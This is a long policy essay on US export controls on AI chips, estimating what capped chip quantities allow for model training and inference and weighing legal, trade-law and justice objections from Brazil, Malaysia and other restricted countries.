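2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 1,700 chips ≈ 1,640 hours, or just under ten weeks

The figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which can cost more than the final run. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's number altogether. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* gives a general formula that, applied to the model's published size, predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. This makes the claim plausible for a model of that design, though it cannot confirm that DeepSeek reported everything it did.

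A single buyer could therefore have reproduced one of the best open-weight models of 2024 in a few months with chips that needed no licence. The model is two years old and would now count as mid-sized, but it is a capable general assistant and far beyond what most national AI programmes have attempted.

A frontier model of 2026 is harder to size up, since AI companies rarely say how many chips they use. BIS made a projection in January 2025 when it set allowances for companies with its national validation. BIS placed each allowance about 12 months behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowance for 2027 was 5.064 billion TPP, so BIS expected the frontier in 2026 to require about that much:

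5.064 billion ÷ 15,800 ≈ 320,000 H100s

*Sovereign by necessity* gives a lower figure than BIS for a frontier cluster, 100,000 GPUs. The gap is smaller than it looks, because 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s have about the same TPP as 228,000 H100s. The country cap of 50,000 H100s was roughly a sixth of BIS's estimate. Governments that signed an agreement with Washington would have had double the cap, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at 1.58 billion TPP, but even that would have been less than a third of BIS's estimate.

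The table below compares four training runs. The chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from July 2024, come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The row for 10²⁶ operations assumes H100s run at 40% of top speed, and the last row assumes 320,000 H100s run for 90 days. All the times assume chips never fail and larger clusters lose no efficiency, so real runs would take longer.

| Training run | Chip-hours | On 1,700 H100s | On 50,000 H100s |
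|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 10 weeks | 2.3 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 million | 2 years | 26 days |
| A model at BIS's 10²⁶ line | 70 million | 4.7 years | 8 weeks |
| A 2026 frontier model, on BIS's projection | 690 million | 46 years | 19 months |

A country that put its whole cap into one data centre could thus have trained a model past 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS set for advanced models, in about two months. That model would still have been well short of the frontier. A frontier training run would have taken 19 months, too long to compete with rivals who finish in three. The cap therefore kept countries from leading in frontier training but allowed nearly all other uses of AI.

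### How many people could the chips serve?

DeepSeek also published figures for inference. In early 2025 it reported that an eight-chip H800 server generated about 14,800 output tokens a second, which is 1,850 per chip. If 1,700 chips all worked at that rate for a day, they would produce:

1,700 × 1,850 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 272 billion tokens

This is too optimistic because the figure covers only the servers that generate answers, and DeepSeek used other servers to process users' questions and documents. Over one day in February 2025, its service produced 168 billion output tokens on an average of 227 servers, or about 1,814 chips. That is roughly 1,070 tokens a second per chip, which is a better number for planning. DeepSeek ran its whole public service on only slightly more chips than the small-order exemption would have let one buyer import in a year.

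A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 10,000 tokens a day is around 7,500 words of answers, which is heavy use of a chatbot. Someone might use a million a day by having software agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) write code or search files for hours. DeepSeek's users typically received 20 to 22 tokens a second, and at that speed a single agent would need about 13 hours to write a million tokens.

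| People served | 1,700 chips, peak rate | 1,700 chips, actual rate | 50,000 chips, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10,000 tokens a day | 27 million | 16 million | 460 million |
| At 1 million tokens a day | 270,000 | 157,000 | 4.6 million |

These numbers hold only if people spread their use evenly over the day. DeepSeek needed 278 servers at its busiest, so an operator that had to meet peak demand with its own chips would serve nearly a fifth fewer people. The numbers would fall to a third for a language that takes three times as many tokens as English. A larger model would run more slowly, while better software and newer chips with more memory would speed it up.

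A hospital group with 5,000 doctors and nurses who each use 50,000 tokens a day would need three chips at DeepSeek's actual rate. Small installations process far fewer tokens per chip than large ones, but even at a tenth of that rate the group would need only 27. A school system with 10 million pupils who each use 5,000 tokens a day would need about 540 chips at the full rate. Both would have been far below the cap of 50,000 and could have bought their chips without a licence.

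### What do the critics ask for?

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, does not separate frontier training from everyday use in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Kumar writes that without sufficiently powerful chips a country cannot train competitive models, run them at scale, or take part in the frontier of a technology that is changing medicine, agriculture and public administration. The claim about training is right for frontier models. The claim about running models at scale depends on the scale, and a country could easily apply AI to farming without owning any advanced chips.

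Kumar also describes the cap as the number of chips a country could receive before licences were needed. In fact, buyers needed a licence for anything beyond a small order, and BIS would begin refusing licences once a country reached the cap. The mistake makes the rule sound milder for large buyers than it was, and it leaves out the small-order exemption that would have covered a hospital.

BIS also blurred the line between frontier training and everyday use. It promised that advanced models would bring personal tutors for schoolchildren, better climate models and a more productive drug industry, but these were the same "dual-use" models whose spread it wanted to control. Unless BIS was overselling what frontier models add to tutoring, restricting them would make it harder for schools to get good tutors.

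The Cairo Review's essay treats the economics more carefully, separating the market for small models from the market for frontier models. In its account, many firms can afford to build small models, which handle everyday advice and coding, but frontier models keep getting more expensive and a few companies are likely to dominate that market. The essay asks Washington to limit controls to "truly strategic technologies" and to check whether they work, but explicitly does not ask for unrestricted access. It also suggests that countries in the Middle East and North Africa buy infrastructure together.

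The essay is less careful about the law when it says that under the Diffusion Rule companies could not make models such as GPT-4, Gemini or Claude available to users in some countries without authorisation. BIS controlled copies of a model's parameters, not its use through an app or API, and outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold anyway. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the essay's worry about API access being shut off was better founded.

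President Lula distinguished frontier training from everyday use at a meeting on digital sovereignty on 11 August. *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto* (Abrão, 2026) reports him saying that Brazil was ready for AI, but would compete with itself and do what mattered to Brazil rather than compete with China or the United States. The government's priorities were agriculture, health and energy, where the country has unusual data, and an AI in Portuguese, perhaps with partners such as Spain.

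The obstacles he named were access to data and the loss of skilled staff, not chips. He complained of a "republic of data owners" in which ministries hoard information to keep their power, and of young specialists who leave for jobs abroad as Brazilian footballers leave for Real Madrid. Adapted and mid-sized models would meet nearly all of these aims. Three months later BIS put Brazil on its list, and Brazilian-owned buyers now need a licence even for the modest hardware these models need.

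The table orders the main critiques by how much they demand. The last column shows whether a rule restricting only frontier training would satisfy each critic.

| Critic | Access demanded | Satisfied by a frontier-only rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Khalid | Open-source models that no government can withhold | Yes |
| Kwet | Software and networks that users own and can alter | Yes, on access; dependence would remain |
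| CSIS | Freedom to adapt open-weight models and build local ones | Yes |
| Lula | Models in Portuguese and for Brazil's own industries | Yes |
| The Cairo Review | Everything except truly strategic technology | Yes, if the rule were narrow |
| Queiroz | Chips for Brazilian companies on the same terms as American-owned ones | Mostly |
| Shekhar | Chips for any country with no record of diversion | Only with evidence against the country |
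| Ahmad | Ownership of AI, not rental | Partly |
| Lucena | The most advanced chips, so that Brazil is not confined to simpler AI | No |
| Kumar | A place at the frontier and a say in the rules | No |
| China's peaceful-uses resolutions | Any technology for peaceful purposes | No |

About six of these eleven critics could accept a rule aimed only at frontier training, which undermines the suggestion that critics want the United States to hand out its most dangerous technology. But apart from Lula and the Cairo Review's author, hardly any say so explicitly. A reader who sees only the phrase "access to AI" could easily think Khalid and China's diplomats are asking for the same thing.

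Malaysia and Singapore don't fit the table because their data centres rent computing power to other companies. Those customers decide whether to use it for training or inference, and the operators may not know which.

### The defence that rests on the distinction

The best case for controls on the Global South is that new dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, appear first in the most capable models. By this argument, restricting less capable models would harm poor countries a good deal and achieve nothing, because those models are already on computers all over the world. If BIS restricts only the largest clusters and the newest unpublished parameters, people everywhere can still use the models, download open ones and adapt them, while each new generation spreads slowly enough for developers to study its risks first.

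The calculations support much of this for the Diffusion Rule. An allowance could have served 16 million chatbot users or trained a DeepSeek-V3 in ten weeks, so it was not a blockade. A company in India or Nigeria that met American security standards could have applied for far more. Its allowance for the end of 2026 would have been about 270,000 H100s in each country where it operated, more than five times the country's own cap.

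The US government also offers help with everyday use of AI. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, has invited American companies to propose complete AI packages for foreign buyers. The packages it selects may get diplomatic support and priority in export licensing, but selection does not guarantee a licence or a contract.

BIS weakened its own argument in the Diffusion Rule by conceding that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless trusted organisations abroad obtained large numbers of chips or the models themselves. It expected these organisations to find uses that American companies would miss. So even in BIS's view, renting an American model is not a complete substitute for having the hardware.

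A larger problem is that this defence fits a rule that was never put into practice. Under current law, a Brazilian-owned hospital group that wants one eight-chip server needs permission, though nobody thinks it will train a frontier model. Officials can answer that the requirement is instead meant to stop chips from being passed on to China. A chip smuggled there from Brazil is just as useful whatever use the buyer declared.

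Small orders can also add up. Fewer than 400 front companies, each using a 1,700-chip exemption in full, could have bought as much computing power in one year as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The risk of diversion to China is a reasonable argument against generous exemptions, but a government that relies on it can no longer reassure Brazil that the controls concern only frontier training.

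### Do the thresholds age?

Critics often say that any fixed limit soon goes out of date. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which took about an eleventh of the chip-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, released only five months earlier by Meta, and performed about as well or better. The paper concludes that even very effective hardware controls cannot entirely stop a restricted country's models from improving.

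As methods improve, the same 1,700 chips can be used to train a better model and answer more questions each year. This helps a country that wants useful AI, but not one that wants to keep pace with the leaders, because they have the better methods too and keep adding chips. On BIS's schedule, 50,000 H100s was the size of a frontier cluster in about the spring of 2024. By the end of 2027, when the cap was due for renewal, a cluster of that size would have been more than three years behind the frontier.

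BIS's control on model parameters would have loosened automatically as open models improved, because it exempted any unpublished model weaker than the best open-weight one. The hardware controls have no such mechanism, and the single-chip threshold set in October 2023 still covers Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. A Thai university that wants to buy second-hand A100s for teaching needs a licence, just as a company ordering the newest hardware does. Critics have a good case here, and BIS could address their complaint simply by raising the threshold every year or two.

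### Agents and everyday demand

The second reply is that everyday use may come to need much more compute. The same chips that could serve 16 million people at 10,000 tokens a day each could serve only 157,000 at a million. If one Brazilian in ten, or about 21 million people, came to rely on agents at the higher rate, serving them at DeepSeek's 2025 throughput would take some 230,000 H100s. That is more than four times the old cap, without any model training.

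This estimate relies on a guess about users' habits and on old performance figures. The cost of producing a token has fallen quickly, and agents can use small models for simple steps. But even if better methods made each chip five times as productive, Brazil would need 46,000 H100s for this one purpose, which is nearly all of the old cap. In 2024 it was fair to say that only frontier training needed large numbers of chips and ordinary use needed few, but this is already less true.

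Under the controls, those Brazilians might still be able to use agents through American services or American-owned data centres in São Paulo. But as demand grows, more of the economy runs on foreign machines. The complaint then becomes one about dependence rather than access, and the distinction between training and use does little to address it.

### One chip, two purposes

In comments to BIS, the American chip industry's association described AI chips as highly effective for both training and inference (SIA, 2025). The association lobbies for companies that want to sell more of these chips, but nobody disputes the point. DeepSeek used the same servers for both. Each night, when fewer people used its chatbot, the company moved servers from the chatbot to its researchers for training.

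BIS therefore cannot allow a country 50,000 chips for chatbots without also allowing it 50,000 chips for training, unless somebody inspects the data centre. The technical distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference, although it happens during training. A finished model also answers hard questions better when it has more computing power.

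BIS seems to have accepted this. In December 2024 it restricted fast memory partly because it is important for inference at scale, and in November 2026 it argued that running advanced models could itself support weapons development and cyber-espionage. That is probably correct, but it means defenders can't easily claim that everyday use is harmless and only training needs watching. They need to argue instead that a few thousand chips anywhere are harmless but a few hundred thousand might not be.

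A rule based on scale could limit the size of a linked cluster instead of a country's total. Frontier training needs chips that are close together and constantly exchanging data, while a chatbot can run on a hundred separate sites. In the November rule, BIS already counts data centres that share work over a network as one, and the limit could use the same definition. Operators might still cheat by linking sites later, and researchers are getting better at training across distant ones. Even so, such a limit would match the stated danger better than requiring a licence for every server.

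### Is exclusion from the frontier itself the injury?

Kumar and Lucena object to countries being confined to second-best AI, so offering those countries chatbots and open-weight models in place of frontier training does not answer their complaint. The UN General Assembly's phrase about "equal opportunities" to design and develop AI is consistent with this objection. These critics can also cite the Diffusion Rule, in which BIS gave American technological leadership as an aim alongside keeping dangerous models from adversaries, which means that keeping other countries behind was at least partly the intention.

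Almost none of these countries could afford to train a frontier model, even without export controls. At $30,000 to $50,000 per installed GPU, a cluster of 320,000 would cost roughly $10 billion to $16 billion, about eight to thirteen times the budget of India's government AI programme. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about rising costs and predicts that few organisations anywhere will be able to keep competing. Outside China, only the Gulf monarchies, and perhaps India or a group of governments acting together, could plausibly have tried to train a frontier model by 2026 even if BIS had imposed no controls.

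Everyone else loses the possibility of frontier training more than an actual project. That loss could still matter in time, because engineers learn to build the next generation of models by building this one, and a country that has never trained a large model will find it hard to start when the price falls. But critics who make this argument should say openly that it is about frontier training, and not rely on sympathy for everyday uses in clinics and classrooms.

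Lula's government has not made that argument. It said it was not in a race with the great powers, and since November it has complained that a Brazilian laboratory with these limited aims needs the US government's permission to buy the chips it requires.

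## Do the controls wrong the countries they restrict?

The United States can inconvenience a Brazilian laboratory by making it ask for permission to buy chips without wronging Brazil. Brazil has a legal complaint only if the United States has broken a rule that binds it. Brazil has a moral complaint if the United States treats it unjustifiably, which can happen even when the treatment is lawful, as states do many lawful things they can't justify. Critics often fail to separate these complaints, and the legal one is weaker.

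### Sovereign equality and the right to development

Shivam Kumar makes the fullest legal argument, in Völkerrechtsblog. Kumar accepts that states have a right to control their exports, that international law limits this right only modestly, and that the American controls may serve legitimate security interests. But Kumar objects that the United States ranked all other states without negotiating with them. In Kumar's view, this undermines the sovereign equality of states, a principle of the UN Charter, and the right to development, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1986. The ranked states also had no international forum to contest their rank, no right to an explanation and no appeal.

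Kumar wrote in June 2026 about the three tiers, which BIS had abandoned a year earlier without enforcing them. But the US government drew up the November list of five countries just as unilaterally, so Kumar's argument applies to it too.

Sovereign equality gives every state the same legal standing, but it does not oblige a state to trade with all others on the same terms. In a 1986 ruling on the US embargo against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal duty requires it to continue. The court found that the embargo did break a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. A government therefore has a legal right to buy another country's chips only if a treaty or other specific duty obliges that country to sell them.

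The Declaration on the Right to Development is a UN General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. It passed by 146 votes to one, with eight abstentions, and the United States cast the vote against. It gives states the main responsibility for their own people's development and a general duty to cooperate with one another, but does not require them to sell particular goods. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes the right binding, but only on African governments. In the best-known case under it, the African Commission found that Kenya had violated the right by evicting the Endorois people from their land. The UN Human Rights Council sent the Assembly a draft covenant on the right in 2023, but it would bind only the states that chose to join.

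Critics have a stronger legal argument about the reach of the rules, which Kumar describes but does not press. A state's right to control what leaves its territory does not obviously extend to a chip that travels from Taiwan to Brazil. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, on the grounds that they were American-owned or used American technology. The European Community protested that this broke international law. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver goods bound for the Soviet Union despite the ban, and the administration lifted the measures that November. China now makes the same objection. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction".

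Taiwan's government has the best claim to object to American controls on chips made in Taiwan, but it cooperates with them. Brazil's claim is strongest when a Brazilian company needs American permission to sell its used chips to another company in the same city.

### What trade law forbids and excuses

Trade law is more promising for the critics because the United States has signed the treaties that make it up. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties, including those imposed through export licences. Article I forbids a member to treat trade with one member worse than trade with another. BIS requires a licence for most chips going to Brazil but not for those going to Argentina, and both countries belong to the WTO. On its face, this policy breaks both articles,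 so the United States needs an exception.

The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three cases. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or other goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment (Jean Monnet Program, 2025), or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

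No WTO panel had ruled on this exception before the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had made lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and had barred some goods from crossing its territory at all. It argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, taking part as a third party, also argued that the matter was not one for judges. The panel disagreed. It divided the exception into four questions and ruled on who answers each:

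| Question | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | An objective one |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | Good faith, with a fuller explanation the further the emergency is from armed conflict |
| Do the measures relate to those interests? | The panel | They need only be plausible |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state | None |

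The panel ruled for Russia. It accepted even Russia's vague account of its interests because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

If Brazil brought a case over chips, the United States would have to show that it faced an emergency in its relations with China. A later panel made that harder in 2022, when it rejected an American security defence of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry a "China" label, because relations had not come close to breaking down. Relations with China have not either, since Washington approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese companies last month. The clause on military supplies requires no emergency, but it would be much harder to apply to chips for a hospital in Recife than to a shipment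 that was probably on its way to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

Brazil could also cite a 1947 debate, reprinted in the panel's report, in which the US delegate warned against an exception so broad that countries could pursue a commercial purpose "under the guise of security". Brazil's best evidence of such a purpose would be the exemption for American-owned buyers and BIS's stated wish to promote American technology. BIS could answer that it exempts these buyers because it can punish them more easily. The plausibility test is so lenient that either side could win.

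Winning would achieve little, however. A member that loses before a panel may appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the ruling does not bind anyone while the appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has had no members since 2020 because the United States blocks appointments, so no appeal can be heard. Trade Law Daily (2024) describes the Hong Kong case as in limbo for this reason. The WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that Washington appealed again on 24 February 2026, in a dispute with China over tax credits, and that Colombia, speaking for 130 members, regretted the WTO's 95th failure to start filling the vacancies. All five countries on the list could still file a complaint, so Kumar is wrong that affected states have no forum at all, but none could expect an enforceable judgment.

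### China's complaint at the WTO

On 12 December 2022, China filed a WTO complaint against the United States over its chip export controls by requesting consultations (*United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products*, 2022). Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reports the charge that Washington had stretched national security too far. Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* describes such a request as the first step in a long procedure. If the talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel after 60 days.

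China appears never to have asked for a WTO panel. The last recorded steps in the case concern who could attend the talks. Taiwan asked to join, and in its reply the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reserved its position that the WTO cannot review national security questions. In February 2023 the United States refused a similar request from Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The case was still on USTR's list of disputes this June. When Guo responded to the new rule in November, he promised "necessary steps" and did not mention the WTO.

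China has reasons not to pursue the case. An American appeal would keep any ruling in China's favour from taking effect, and other countries could use a strict reading of the security exception to challenge China's own export licences for rare earths. In 2014, China lost a WTO case over earlier limits on rare-earth exports.

### Three arguments from justice

A lawful policy can still be unjust. The Cairo Review's essay gives three arguments that restrictions on AI infrastructure are unjust. Each draws on a philosopher who wrote about the world economy before any country restricted AI chip exports.

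Aaron James, in *Fairness in Practice* (2012), treats international trade as a shared practice in which countries rely on one another's markets and owe one another a fair division of the gains. The essay borrows James's example of intellectual property, where strict rules may be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones, which lose more from them. The argument applies to chips only if the controls reduce poor countries' gains from trade. This is mostly false for Kenya or Peru, where few buyers need a licence. It is more plausible for Brazil, where the rule gives American-owned companies an advantage over local ones. A defender can reply that all WTO members accepted a security exception when they joined, so using it is part of the practice. That would excuse a control on diversion, but not a commercial advantage that isn't needed to prevent diversion.

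The second argument comes from Laura Valentini's *Justice in a Globalized World* (2011), which counts a rule as coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably places serious limits on someone's freedom, compared with the freedom they would have without it. Coercion is not always wrong, but whoever exercises it must be able to justify it to those subject to it. Chip controls can fit this definition because BIS restricts a sale that both Nvidia and a Brazilian company want to make, whereas a shopkeeper who won't sell you bread has not coerced you. Refusing a licence would limit the buyer's freedom seriously enough to count, and a long delay might, but granting one within a fortnight probably wouldn't.

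The third comes from Charles Beitz's *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), which argued that countries now depend on one another so heavily that principles of fair distribution, which philosophers had applied within a state, hold across the world. The essay adds that computing power increasingly works like a critical natural resource, comparable to energy or water. That comparison is weak, because Beitz's separate argument about natural resources relied on the fact that nobody made the oil under a country, so nobody deserves it more than anyone else, whereas engineers made the chips. His point about interdependence fits chips very well, though. Taiwanese factories make them with Dutch lithography machines, and Malaysia, which tests and packages a good part of the world's semiconductors, now needs permission to import the best ones.

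But Beitz's argument is too broad to be a criticism of export controls in particular. If it is right, rich countries owe poor ones a large share of the world's wealth, and Kenya's main grievance is that it can't afford the chips. Dropping every licence requirement would do almost nothing to address that. Valentini's argument is narrower and more useful, because it is about something Washington does and implies that Washington must justify it.

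### The security case

The case for restricting Brazil and Malaysia rests on the risk that China will use chips sold there, not on suspicion of either country. BIS says that advanced models could help a hostile government develop weapons of mass destruction, improve its conventional weapons, spy and carry out sabotage through computer networks, and spread disinformation. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so private ownership of a data centre in China does not reliably keep the state out. A chip works equally well whether it arrives directly or through a shell company in Johor, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Chinese companies can also use chips remotely, without importing them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, sold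 them this kind of access. If Washington controlled only direct sales to China, any willing middleman could defeat the policy.

Developing countries have themselves asked arms exporters to worry about middlemen. Argentina, Costa Rica and Kenya were among the seven governments that launched the campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which requires exporting states to assess the risk that weapons will be diverted. The treaty lists refusing the sale as one possible precaution. The same reasoning applies to AI chips, although they differ from weapons.

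The third part of the case is that almost every state gains if dangerous capabilities spread slowly, and poor states may gain most. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals crippled its finance ministry's computers. A government with few security engineers benefits from each year that such attackers lack better tools. The Cairo Review's essay also reports the argument that a lead of a few years gives American developers time to make AI safe, whereas a close race would push them towards short-term gains in capability.

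The essay replies that controls may not work, since companies design around them and China has more reason to build its own chips. This is only partly convincing, because an imperfect control can still cause delay and raise costs. The essay's second reply, that powers governments acquire for security tend to spread to other purposes, is stronger. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra, a research fellow at a Brazilian law school, argues that the American controls conflate national security with industrial policy. The danger can be real even if the motives are mixed, but a defender of the controls then has to show that each provision serves security, and cannot simply point to China.

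The essay goes further and objects to weighing justice against security at all, because justice might set strict requirements that can't be traded off against other considerations. But it also calls security a legitimate concern and doesn't ask for unrestricted access, so its own recommendations involve some weighing of the two.

### What can Washington ask of a transit country?

A country that BIS lists only because chips might pass through it is like an innocent driver stopped by police who are checking every car to catch one smuggler. The driver has to put up with the stop, but could fairly complain if the police had an easier way to find the smuggler, held drivers for hours, or waved through every car with local plates. The country could complain on the same grounds.

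Washington had other methods. It already required a licence for any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, as Quartz (2026) reports. It can also blacklist individual firms, as it did with Megaspeed. Thirteen months before the rule, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator who wants strict controls on China, called Malaysia a high-risk transshipment point but credited its officials with cracking down. Cotton's letter suggested helping them screen the owners of data centres. It also suggested using software that reveals a chip's location and offering faster customs clearance for chips that carry it.

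BIS can reply that smugglers hide their ownership, that blacklisting comes after the chips have gone, and that Malaysia cannot yet identify who imports them. That is a reasonable argument for some licensing in Malaysia. The argument is much weaker for Brazil, because BIS has published no evidence of diversion there.

The size of the burden is also hard to defend. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 8 × 15,800, or 126,400. BIS lets any data centre that already has its chips supply Chinese companies with up to 12 million TPP without a licence. A Brazilian hospital buying that server therefore needs permission for about 1% of the computing power that a Kenyan data centre may rent to Chinese companies without any. BIS has a reason to treat the two differently, since an operator can cut off a tenant but can't retrieve a smuggled server. Even so, BIS would lose little by exempting very small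 orders from buyers who agree to inspections.

BIS now allows some sales of the H200 to Chinese buyers, on the conditions that a product's sales to China and Macau do not exceed half of its American sales and that the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely. If such conditions make a sale in Shenzhen acceptable, it is hard to see why a public laboratory in Brazil should face more than a quick check.

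If every state benefits from slower proliferation, the five countries on the list are bearing a burden on behalf of the rest. To be fair to them, Washington would then have to make up some of their loss, for example by paying for customs records in Malaysia or guaranteeing a decision within a few weeks.

### Would reasons and a right of review be enough?

Kumar asks, at a minimum, for a principled and public basis for classifying countries, a role for the affected states in setting it, and some procedure for review.

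Companies already have some ability to contest licensing decisions. Before BIS refuses a licence, it normally tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and gives it 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal, but the appeal goes to the head of BIS, and Congress has exempted these decisions from most court review. Governments have less recourse than companies. They may comment on the November rule, like any company or member of the public, but they have no procedure for challenging their country's place on the list.

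Secret intelligence makes review difficult but not impossible. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because the authorities had given him neither reasons nor a hearing. The UN Security Council then created an ombudsperson to review such listings. The ombudsperson can see confidential evidence if governments agree to share it.

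One model for listing countries is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that keeps a "grey list" of states with weak controls on money laundering. It publishes its standards, agrees a plan with each listed government, sends inspectors and removes countries that complete their plans. South Africa, Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso all came off the list in October 2025. A similar procedure would give Malaysia a way off the chip list and require BIS to say what Brazil had done to be on it. The Diffusion Rule went a small way in this direction. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS meant to reward "entities and destinations willing to abide by" security conditions. But Washington alone wrote the conditions and judged who had met them.

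Kumar argues that published criteria would still sort states, and that technologically strong states would have the most say over which criteria count as principled. The grey list is evidence of this, since a poor country can fail its standards for lack of trained investigators. A chip list that rewarded good customs records would be biased against poor countries in the same way. Sorting states is not unjust in itself, but it becomes hard to defend when a state cannot learn why it was given its place or do anything to change it. Public criteria would remove that part of the complaint, though they wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to any American veto over other countries' computers.

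### Nuclear inspectors and the end of CoCom

Shared oversight might treat the restricted countries more fairly. Kumar cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, as proof that an international body can supervise a dangerous technology. As Kumar says, the agency also preserves a hierarchy, because states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the nuclear powers do not have to and always sit on its board.

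The technical comparison is weaker than the political one. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they know roughly how much a bomb needs. They could also count chips, but they could not tell from the count whether a data centre was training a weapons model or running a chatbot. Some researchers propose building monitoring into the chips so that rival countries could verify each other's use. Vipra doubts that anyone would trust it, since the United States could make unmonitored chips for itself or keep a backdoor into everyone else's. Vipra adds that countries have to trust each other before they can make such an agreement, and that depriving other countries of a general-purpose technology destroys that trust.

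Kumar's other precedent is itself about export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris that had no treaty and kept its proceedings secret. Its members closed it in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The new arrangement had a wider membership, published its control lists and held regular meetings to revise them. Kumar claims only that this change spread participation and let outsiders see the basis for the controls, not that it ended the hierarchy.

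The change came because the Soviet Union had collapsed, not because the excluded states had won an argument about fairness. Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar, and Argentina, India, Mexico and South Africa now belong, but none of the five countries on the November list does. Wassenaar is also looser than CoCom. Each member decides for itself what to license, whereas any CoCom member could block another's request for an exception.

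Wassenaar's wider membership also had a drawback, because it works by consensus. Kumar notes that Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced semiconductors since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States responded by acting alone or with a few allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. Any body that gave Brazil and Malaysia a say over chips would have to decide whether to give China one too. The United States would probably ignore the body if China had a veto, but many developing countries would see it as another CoCom if China were left out.
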